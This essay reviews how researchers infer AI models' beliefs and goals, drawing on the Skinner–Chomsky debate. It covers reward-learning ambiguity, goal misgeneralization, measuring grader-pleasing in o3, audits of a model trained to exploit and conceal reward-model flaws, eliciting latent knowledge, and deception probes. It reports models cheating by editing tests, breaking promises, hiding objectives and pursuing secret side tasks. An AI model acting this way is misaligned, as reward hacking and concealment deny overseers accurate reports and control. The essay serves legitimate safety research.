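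Chomsky rejected Skinner's claim that the function is simple. Skinner held that a few external factors, which he had isolated in experiments on rats and pigeons, are enough to predict what people say, and that the speaker contributes very little. Chomsky thought one would naturally expect prediction to also require knowledge of the organism's internal structure, including how it processes information and organizes its behavior. That structure comes from inborn characteristics, maturation and experience. If it is complex, a psychologist who assumes it is trivial will look for the wrong kind of function and run the wrong experiments.

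Chomsky supported this with an argument about the word "stimulus". Skinner held that a person who says "Dutch" in front of a painting is responding to subtle properties of the painting. But the viewer might have said "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner could attribute each of these to some other property of the painting, but only after hearing the remark, so the explanation predicts nothing. In the laboratory, a stimulus is something like a flashing light that reliably changes how often a rat presses a bar. That definition allows predictions, but it covers almost nothing that people say.

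MacCorquodale replied to Chomsky in 1970. He argued that Skinner's book offered the hypothesis that speech obeys the same laws as other learned behavior, and that Chomsky had criticized the hypothesis for not being an established result. He added that several variables act on a speaker at once, including the audience and the speaker's past, so an observer who doesn't know them can't expect to predict what the speaker will say. He complained that Chomsky had attacked views held by other behaviorists, such as the idea that a reinforcement has to reduce a drive like hunger. In a lecture reprinted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner said he was glad MacCorquodale had answered Chomsky.

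MacCorquodale was right that failing to predict a remark about a painting does not refute the hypothesis, since physicists can't predict where a leaf will land either. But physicists can test their laws on simpler objects and then calculate what happens in more complicated cases, and behaviorists had no comparable way to derive predictions about speech from experiments on bar-pressing.

### Anderson's mimicry argument

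Cognitive psychologists then proposed particular internal representations and tested them with new experiments, many of which measured reaction times. Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people a tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or a mirror image. The further the letter was from upright, the longer people took, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. Other psychologists thought that people store images as propositions, which are abstract statements about an object's parts and how they are arranged.

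In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behavior alone cannot settle the dispute over how the mind represents images. Any theory of mental representation has to be tested together with a theory of the processes that use the representation, and a change in one theory can compensate for a change in the other.

Suppose a model encodes a stimulus S into a code R by a process E, transforms it by a process T, and turns the result into a response by a process D. A rival model uses a different code, R*. Let f translate every state of R into its own state of R*, so that f⁻¹ translates back. Now give the rival these processes, reading from right to left:

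E* = f·E,  T* = f·T·f⁻¹,  D* = D·f⁻¹.

T* translates R* back into R, applies T and translates the result into R* again. When the rival runs all three processes, the translations cancel:

D*·T*·E*(S) = D·f⁻¹·f·T·f⁻¹·f·E(S) = D·T·E(S).

The two models therefore give the same response to every stimulus. Suppose a machine doubles numbers. One version stores the number itself, so 8 becomes 16. Another stores its base-2 logarithm, so f(8) = 3, and its T* has to turn 3 into 4, which decodes to 16. Since f·T·f⁻¹ is the same as adding 1, the second machine can do this without first converting the logarithm back to the original number. Anderson found that, in practice, the rival process usually had a similarly simple form. For the tilted letters, a model that stores a grid of filled and empty squares would rotate the grid a little at each step, while a propositional model could change the stated angle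 of the letter's axis by the same amount.

The steps correspond one to one, so the rival also reproduces the reaction times if each T* takes as long as the matching T. Anderson assumed that the rival's machinery could be fast enough to meet this condition, since nobody knew enough about the brain to rule that out.

The argument works only if f is invertible. If the rival code loses a distinction that affects behavior, an experiment can expose the loss. Behavior can therefore show that a system keeps certain information, as it did for the rats in the Y-maze, without showing the format of that information. The freedom that Braun and colleagues found in the hidden layers of linear networks includes a special case of Anderson's construction, in which f is the matrix Q.

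Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. Zenon Pylyshyn, who favored propositions himself, argued that psychologists can compare models using what *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* calls "relative complexity evidence", or evidence about how much harder some tasks are than others. The doubling machines show how this could work. The second machine stores logarithms, so it doubles easily, but to add 5 to the original number it has to convert to an ordinary number and back. If its basic operations each take a fixed amount of time, it will be slow at addition and quick at multiplication, and a machine that stores ordinary numbers will have a different pattern of speeds.

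Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). His original construction remains valid, but it depends on the theorist being free to set the speed of every process. The more tasks a model has to explain with the same basic operations, the less freedom the theorist has to set those speeds. Anderson had allowed that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice of code, and he had made an exception for "decisive physiological data".

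### Serial and parallel processing

A related dispute shows that a better experiment can sometimes break a tie of this kind. In 1966, Saul Sternberg had people memorize a short list of digits and then decide whether a new digit was on it. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to their response time. The natural interpretation is that people check the list one item at a time.

James Townsend showed that a model that checks all the items at once can predict exactly the same times as a serial model, which checks them one by one. Suppose the first model has a fixed total capacity v, divided equally among the unfinished items. With k items left, each has a chance v/k per unit of time of being finished next, so the chance that some item finishes is k · v/k = v. However many items remain, the average wait for the next one is 1/v, and checking n items takes n/v on average. A serial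 model that checks each item at rate v has the same distribution of times. If 1/v is 38 milliseconds, both models fit Sternberg's slope.

Townsend also worked out how to tell the two apart, by slowing down each part of a task separately. Suppose a task involves two checks that each take 200 milliseconds, and that making one of them harder adds 100 milliseconds to it. If we ignore random variation, the total times in milliseconds are:

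| Process | Neither check slowed | One slowed | Both slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 400 | 500 | 600 |
| Parallel, waiting for both checks | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Parallel, stopping at the first to finish | 200 | 200 | 300 |

Slowing both checks delays the response by exactly the sum of the delays from slowing each alone only if the checks run one after the other. The test assumes something about internal processing, namely that the experimenter can slow one check without affecting the other. Where that assumption holds, changing the stimulus provides some of the evidence that an internal intervention would.

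### Is interpretability repeating the cognitive revolution?

Historians call psychology's return to mental representations the cognitive revolution. Davies and Khakzar argue that deep learning is ready for a similar change. They compare behaviorism to methods that explain a network's output by identifying which parts of the input mattered, and cognitive psychology to research on what networks represent and which algorithms they run. They regard the two approaches as complementary.

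The comparison between behaviorism and input-output theories is loose. Skinner explained behavior by an organism's history, while most input-output methods ignore how a network came to behave as it does. Experiments on how training data change a model's later behavior are much closer to his approach.

The history also gives less support to studying internals than the analogy suggests, because cognitive psychologists built their case almost entirely on behavior. The nearest counterpart to the Y-maze is an experiment like Højmark and colleagues' comparison of two copies of o3 with different beliefs about the grader. Such experiments are easier with networks than with rats, because researchers can copy a network and give each copy a different first test. A rat can take its first test only once, so Spence and Lippitt had to use different rats for the hungry and thirsty groups.

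Access to a network's internals matters most where Anderson's argument applies. In the Othello network, "black or white" can be translated into "mine or yours" given whose turn it is, so suitable processes could produce the same moves from either code. Behavior therefore could not have shown which code the network uses. Nanda and colleagues found evidence for "mine or yours" by reading and editing the activations. Researchers also know how many layers a network has and which operations each layer can perform, so they can't defend a rival theory by assuming arbitrarily fast processes.

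Skinner's practical objections therefore mostly don't apply to networks, since researchers can measure and alter the internal states between input and output. His demand for an explanation of those states still applies. If developers find and suppress a model's representation of its grader's preferences, they still need to know what in training produced it, because more of the same training could bring it back.

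Anderson's point that researchers have to test a code together with the processes that use it also applies to deep learning. Davies and Khakzar note that when researchers erase a property from one layer, later layers can sometimes recover it, while more powerful erasure methods risk damaging other information. They also describe a case where removing information about either of two properties changes a model's behavior equally, so researchers can't tell from the experiment which property the model relied on.

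## Inferring a system's goals from behavior and from internals

An argument like Anderson's about mental codes also applies to goals. A goal affects behavior only through some process that selects actions, so different goals can explain the same behavior when paired with different assumptions about that process. The clearest results on this ambiguity come from reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding what they do.

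### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward function and an algorithm looks for behavior that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalized the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They hoped to use it to learn skills from experts and to find out what natural systems are optimizing.

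The environment has a set of states, and P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. A policy specifies which action the system takes in each state. If the system receives reward R(s) in state s, the value of taking action a there is

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states, V(s′) is the reward the system can expect from s′ onward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other action ever has a higher value than the one it takes. For a known policy and environment, each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the rewards, so the observer has to find every R that satisfies all the inequalities.

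Any policy is optimal under many different reward functions. If the reward R is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. Neither does choosing any number Φ(s) for each state and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s) for the starting state, which is the same whatever the system does next. With γ close to 1, this is like giving 5 points for entering a room and taking away 5 for leaving it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the analysis of such ambiguities to more kinds of reward function and more ways of choosing actions.

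Watching the same system in other environments removes some of the ambiguity. If someone always takes a corridor that leads to both the kitchen and the library, we can find out which one they want by watching them in a building where the two are at opposite ends. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. It proves that the agents' behavior determines their reward function up to a constant if we observe them under two different values of the discount factor γ, or in sufficiently different environments.

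### Maximizers, minimizers and habits

These results assume that the observer knows how the system turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They asked whether a machine could learn human preferences by watching people, who often act irrationally, but their argument applies to any system. They describe an agent as a reward function R paired with a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy.

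Suppose a system can press a green or a red button and always presses green. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for green | Reward for red | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Green |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Green |
| Presses green whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Green |

The same construction works for any policy in any number of states. If the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, a maximizer will follow that policy. So will a minimizer of the negated reward, or a system acting from fixed habit. Testing in more environments doesn't distinguish the maximizer from the minimizer, because minimizing the negated reward is the same as maximizing the original in every environment.

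One might hope to pick the right pair by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits a policy π is also a way to compute π, by running the planner on the reward function. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the length of a short piece of extra code. But anyone who has the policy can construct each of the three pairs with a few more lines, so all three are close to the minimum. Reversing both signs in any other pair also takes very little code, which makes the reversed pair about as simple as the original.

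The explanation a person would find reasonable is probably longer. Saying that someone wants to be healthy but gives in to cake requires separating what she wants from what she does by mistake, and that distinction isn't in her policy. The argument isn't fully formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest.

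To get further, one has to assume something about the planner. A common assumption is that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βR), where β measures how rational the system is. If it presses green 88 percent of the time, then

β(R(green) − R(red)) = ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2.

The system prefers green by 2 points if β = 1 and red by 2 points if β = −1. If we assume that β is positive, we can conclude that the system prefers green, but no record of button presses could confirm that assumption.

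How much this matters depends on why someone wants to know the goal. An assistant that wants to help the system has to get the sign right, or it will disconnect the button the system likes. Someone who only wants to predict an AI system's actions can treat a maximizer of R and a minimizer of −R as the same, since they may be two descriptions of one mechanism. The difference between a maximizer and a habit matters more, because further training may change them differently. Researchers can also look for this difference inside a network by checking whether it compares the expected results of its actions before choosing.

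### From a policy to a world model

More encouragingly, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if an agent is good enough at pursuing many different goals, we can learn from its policy how its environment works. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent sees the whole state, the rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent takes a goal as part of its input. For every goal of up to a certain number of steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

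Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with unknown probability p. An experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways: pull the lever n times and have the door open at most r times, or pull it n times and have the door open more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so the experimenter can raise r until the agent's choice switches, and estimate p as r/n. If p is 0.7 and n is 100, the switch should come at around 70. A standard inequality due to Chebyshev limits the error to

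√(2p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ))).

With δ = 0.1, that is about 0.07 for 100 pulls and 0.007 for 10,000, so longer goals reveal more. An agent that plans only one step ahead reveals which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

Knowing an agent's world model is different from knowing its goals. *General agents contain world models* contrasts its theorem, which infers the world model from a policy and known goals, with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a policy and a world model. A locksmith and a burglar may have the same accurate model of a lock. The theorem would recover that model from either of them, but it wouldn't show what they would do without instructions.

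The theorem is also about what the policy determines, so it doesn't imply that some activation in the network encodes p, even though an experimenter can work out p from a long series of choices. No current system is close to optimal for every goal of even moderate length, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the requirement that the agent fully observe its environment.

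### The coin at the end of the level

The agent that learned to run right was trained in CoinRun, a simple video game with enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward function matched what the designers wanted. But in training the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin, reaching the end and touching the wall all earned the same score. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, agents still got past the obstacles, but they often missed the coin and went on to the end. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something its designers didn't intend.

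Agents made this mistake less often when the coin was in a random place in some of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20 percent of the level was enough to make agents collect coins anywhere. The training rewards alone wouldn't predict this, since "go to the last fifth of the level, then look for the coin" earns just as much in training. Training evidently favors some of the goals that fit the rewards over others. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, have since studied this tendency in more than 100 training sequences and 250 new environments, and found that salient features help drive the agents' behavior.

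The CoinRun test was easy to design because both candidate goals were visible places on a screen, so experimenters could separate them by moving the coin. A language model's candidate goals may include pleasing its grader, and the grader's approval has no location that an experimenter could change.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues got around this by changing what the model believed about the grader. Capable models may recognize a prompt that states the grader's preferences as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one case and submitted the code that users would prefer. Instead, they used thousands of invented documents that described what people or graders wanted but never how an AI responded, so a model couldn't copy the behavior from them.

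In early trials, they changed beliefs about only one party at a time, which didn't work. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and it read documents in which EU law favored a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. The final design therefore always sets two parties against each other. If R₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader likes it and the other party dislikes it, and R₂ is how often it does so when the preferences are swapped, the measure is

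Δ = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

A positive Δ means that the model tends to do what the grader rewards. Using log-odds keeps Δ sensitive to changes in rates near 0 or 100 percent. For the o3 checkpoints choosing whether to break a promise, the published rates give a Δ of about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one. The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded task completion, so nearly all of its Δ came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty.

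To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favored the grader. That explanation is plausible, but it means the method can misidentify a model whose preferences are weak.

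They then measured harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four points in o3's training. Across 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, the leadership and a fictional EU law. The gaps between other pairs of parties changed little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents. The method also identified models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift toward the grader was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points.

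The rise during training has so far appeared in only one training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could come from a poor setup.

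### Which traits training spreads

Knowledge of how a system was trained can also help to narrow down its goals. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common, and any trait that tends to come with a high score becomes more common too. Suppose that a model thinks about its grader in 20 percent of its answers, and that these answers score 0.8 on average while the others score 0.6. The overall average is 0.64. In a simple model of training, each step multiplies the frequency of an answer by 1 plus the difference between its score and the average, so the share of answers with the trait grows to 0.20 × 1.16, or 23.2 percent. In general, the change equals the covariance between the trait and the score:

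change in the trait's average = Cov(trait, score).

This is a special case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, the reward depended only on an action's quality. A trait positively correlated with quality still became more common, and negatively correlated traits became rarer. The paper also tests the equation on small language models, measuring some traits from the models' outputs and others from their activations.

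Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a broader framework of this kind, called Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It breaks down the change in a trait into the training pressures behind it, so that developers can identify which pressure is spreading an unwanted trait. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If 10,000 training steps are spread over 100 environments, a habit that helps in only one of them gets reinforced in about 100 steps, while considering what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis, because reward-seeking can dominate in that model even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is diverse enough.

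This prediction is awkward for developers because more varied training fixed the CoinRun agent. Varied training removes goals that fail in some environments, but a model that seeks reward never fails by the grader's standard. The covariance also cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some further aim, if both always earn the same score.

### Auditing a model with a planted objective

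In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared searches for a model's hidden objective with and without access to its internals. They trained a language model on invented documents about the flaws of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these supposed flaws and to avoid revealing it. The model also exploited flaws that it had only read about, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviors it was trained to perform.

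Four teams that didn't know the objective then had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. The successful teams used behavioral tests, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which are tools that break a network's activations down into separate features.

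The result favors more access, but it doesn't show how much access to the internals helped, because the same three teams also had the training data. Those data included documents that described the flaws outright, and a real model's training data may contain nothing so explicit. Four teams is also a very small sample. The fourth team also missed evidence that could be found from behavior. Marks and colleagues later got the model to disclose relevant information by having it write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to keep quiet had less effect.

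Behavioral audits have improved since then, and language models now carry out many of them. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate models with hidden behaviors. At first it learned to report alarming findings that it hadn't established. After they changed the reward and added harmless models to the training, it scored 72.7 on audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and it rarely raised false alarms. But they cite evidence that the auditing systems in use at AI companies mostly fail against models trained to resist them.

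In both studies, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted it. For goals that nobody planted, some of the best internal evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues summarize. Linear probes showed that the model's activations differed between environments where cheating was easier and those where it was harder, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic changed the activations to suppress the model's representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and it earned less reward.

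That is good evidence that the model represents its grader and uses the representation. It is weaker evidence of a goal, because a model that wanted to help users might also think about the grader to work out what a vague task required, and it would also get less reward if it couldn't. A more direct test would edit the model's representation of the grader's preferences, leave its representation of the developers' preferences alone, and see which one its actions follow. This would keep the contrast that Højmark and colleagues designed without the long fine-tuning that turns each copy into a different network. However, researchers would first have to find where the model stores the two preferences and show that they can change one without disturbing the other.

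## Latent knowledge and deception

We can't always tell from a model's answers what it believes or what it wants. In Christiano and colleagues' example of camera tampering, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system picks the plan that its predictor expects to produce the best-looking footage, and that plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

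Engineers could add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about the room. They would train it on scenes simple enough for people to know the answers. If z is the predictor's state and v(z) is the footage it predicts, the engineers want a direct translator, T(z), which works out from z where the diamond is. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in the room, the translator can search those points for a diamond. But the engineers might get a human simulator, H(v(z)), which answers as a person would from the footage alone. In every training scene T(z) = H(v(z)), so the two reporters have the same loss. If people mislabel some scenes in a predictable way, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

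The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 proposed solutions and compares two scenes with identical footage. The reporters answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happened | Predicted footage | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed in place | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it and faked the footage | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | No |

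The predictor's states z₁ and z₂ differ, but v(z₁) = v(z₂), so the human simulator has to give the same answer twice.

Better training data help only up to a point. One person could tamper with the camera in ways that fool other people, then label the scene correctly. Training on these examples would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. A reporter that simulates the best human investigator would still pass but would miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands.

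In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable given what it observes. A forecaster who sincerely predicts sun on a day that turns out rainy is honest but not truthful. If the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, a capable system can earn full marks in training either by being honest or by simulating the grader. A training method that selects systems only by their training score may produce either kind.

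The theorem depends on that indifference. But gradient descent favors some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, as the CoinRun agents showed, and it might favor honesty. The theorem shows that feedback on answers can't guarantee honesty, but not how likely a dishonest system is.

### What internals would have to supply

Giving the reporter access to the predictor's state isn't enough, because the human simulator has that access too and uses only the footage. Engineers need a reason other than the reporter's answers to prefer one function of z over the other.

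Christiano and colleagues considered how the reporter computes its answer. The human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to ours, so engineers could favor the translator by penalizing complicated reporters. But if the predictor represents the room as atoms or fields, the mapping could be more complicated than the model of human reasoning.

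Engineers could also penalize reporters for using the later steps of the predictor's computation, since the predictor may determine where the diamond is before it determines what the camera will show. But suppose a thief rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond, then steals it only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then determine that people will believe the diamond is safe before it determines whether the thief takes it.

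Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case, so these counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it usually would. They also show that the predictor's internals would need a variable that differs between the two scenes and tracks the diamond itself, not people's beliefs about it, even where nobody can check. The predictor should also use this variable. If it predicts that the fake picture will tear next week and reveal an empty pedestal, it is using the fact that the diamond is gone, and a reporter that says the diamond is still there is withholding something the system knows.

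### What makes a statement deceptive

A reporter that simulates people can say false things without trying to fool anyone. A system deceives when it tries to mislead someone with a statement that it represents as false. The statement is observable behavior, but whether the system represents it as false depends on an internal state. The statement may even turn out to be true. Someone who tells a rival that a shop is closed, believing it open, is trying to deceive even if the shop has closed early. Trying to mislead also requires the system to represent a goal, giving the listener a false belief, and to select its outputs to achieve it.

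In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define deception without requiring a false statement, and they adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect fools predators with its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play outside may have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. Smith and colleagues want detectors to catch deception like the poker player's. Behavioral experiments can help distinguish it from the dog's by varying what the listener seems to believe and checking whether the deceiver adjusts.

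On their largely behavioral account, a system believes something to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. Such a belief need not correspond to any single internal variable. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, but find each one by searching through possible moves, without encoding the idea of a discovered attack. If a language model's lies similarly lack a common internal representation, a probe trained on some of them won't detect the rest.

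### Searching activations for the truth

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a way to look for a model's beliefs without relying on its answers or on human labels. The method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the activations for both. A probe assigns the two versions probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Exactly one version is true, so the method looks for the probe that minimizes

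(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

averaged over the questions. The first term penalizes inconsistency, and the second penalizes a probe that gives everything a probability of 0.5.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy these conditions. A probe could set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question that mentions a bank, and do the reverse for every other question. Both terms would then be zero, although the probe contains no information about the right answers. In their experiments, methods of this kind found whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. Contrast-consistent search first removes the most obvious difference between the two versions, the "Yes" or "No" itself. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method then implicitly assumes that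 knowledge is the next most prominent feature. Farquhar and colleagues also expect future methods of this kind to have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates, because a character's opinions can be consistent too.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four standards for calling an internal state a belief. The state should be right about things we would expect the model to know (accuracy), fit together logically across statements (coherence), and take the same form for different subjects (uniformity), and the model should act on it (use). Accuracy or coherence alone is too weak a test, because many internal structures will pass it on a limited set of sentences. Uniformity would let researchers fit a probe on familiar subjects and apply it to new ones. But in the vault, a variable for what people will believe about the diamond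 could meet all four standards in every scene that people can check.

Labels don't always remove the ambiguity either. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a language model on a game in which it should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted on those trials could be detecting either. Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. With rivals, the probe scored 0.006, so it ranked the trials almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

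The successful probe needed labeled lies, and the vault's engineers can't label tampering they don't detect. The probe also had about twice as many training examples, and it may have been reading a copy of the bit that the game states in the prompt.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found that linear probes can detect a concept in a model's activations even when the model's output doesn't mention it. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for descriptions that left something out, such as an Arctic scene with no white bear. The descriptions didn't contain the forbidden words, but with activations averaged over all tokens, the probes' scores were up to 0.63 higher than for prompts that never brought the concept up.

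An instruction not to mention a white bear contains the concept, which makes this result less surprising. The effect persisted when the instruction described the animal without naming it, but a description still identifies the animal. The probes' scores were highest when the prompt asked the model to include the concept, so telling it not to mention something didn't make the concept more prominent than usual. Ramnauth and Scassellati didn't establish whether the persisting activations affect the output. The experiment does show that a model's failure to mention a concept is poor evidence that it isn't representing it.

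### Why labeled lies are hard to get

Most recent deception detectors are probes trained on examples labeled honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can rarely be sure of the labels. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a reflex, without intending to make Alice believe anything. Prompts that ask for deception may produce fiction instead. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents. When the president asked whether the documents were secure, it falsely said they were, but it also wrote stage directions, including "I snap to attention", which suggests it was telling a story.

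A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying it was Qwen under most questioning. They think it may have believed this, in which case its answers were mistaken but not deceptive.

Researchers could settle for detecting any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. Labels taken from a model's written reasoning miss any deception that it doesn't write down. If researchers train a known belief into a model, they still have to check that the model acquired it, which is harder if the training also teaches the model to hide the belief. A detector trained on simple lies may well generalize to strategic ones, but without reliable examples of strategic deception, nobody can confirm that it does.

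In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to get better examples by training 13 models to hold a hidden belief, mention it in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. One type of model believed that the user was female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form *allée*, but when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. The translation is behavioral evidence of the belief, much as a hungry rat's turn toward the food is evidence that it knows where the food is.

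Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The belief may be stated clearly in the conversation, the model may state it once the researchers remove a pressure to say otherwise, or the model may have needed to learn it to do well in training. None of these requires looking inside the network. A probe trained on labels from this evidence adds information when it also detects lies that can't be identified from the conversation.

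### How well deception probes work

In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research reported a linear probe that detected at least 96 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the released code set the probe's threshold. With that corrected, the probe detected 73.2 percent of deceptive responses.

Cooney and colleagues then compared the Apollo probe with a new one that reads a model's activations when it answers "Did you lie?" Both probes used thresholds that flagged 1 percent of responses to ordinary requests. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. When prompts told models to lie, the median was 0.85 for the Apollo probe and 0.81 for the new one. On the models trained to lie, the medians fell to 0.52 and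 0.65. Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but its task was easier because the researchers had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with more data and larger probes. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, making about three-quarters of them by adding follow-up questions to existing datasets. Almost every lie in these transcripts contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers across many tokens. To use it, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", insert the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and compare the probe's scores.

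In one test, AI agents worked on ordinary computer tasks, and in some runs their instructions included a secret side task. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe for the largest Qwen model flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a Kimi K3 monitor did. This is strong evidence that probes can compete with text monitors at a fraction of the cost. However, the researchers set the thresholds on the test data, so the false-positive rate could be higher on new tasks.

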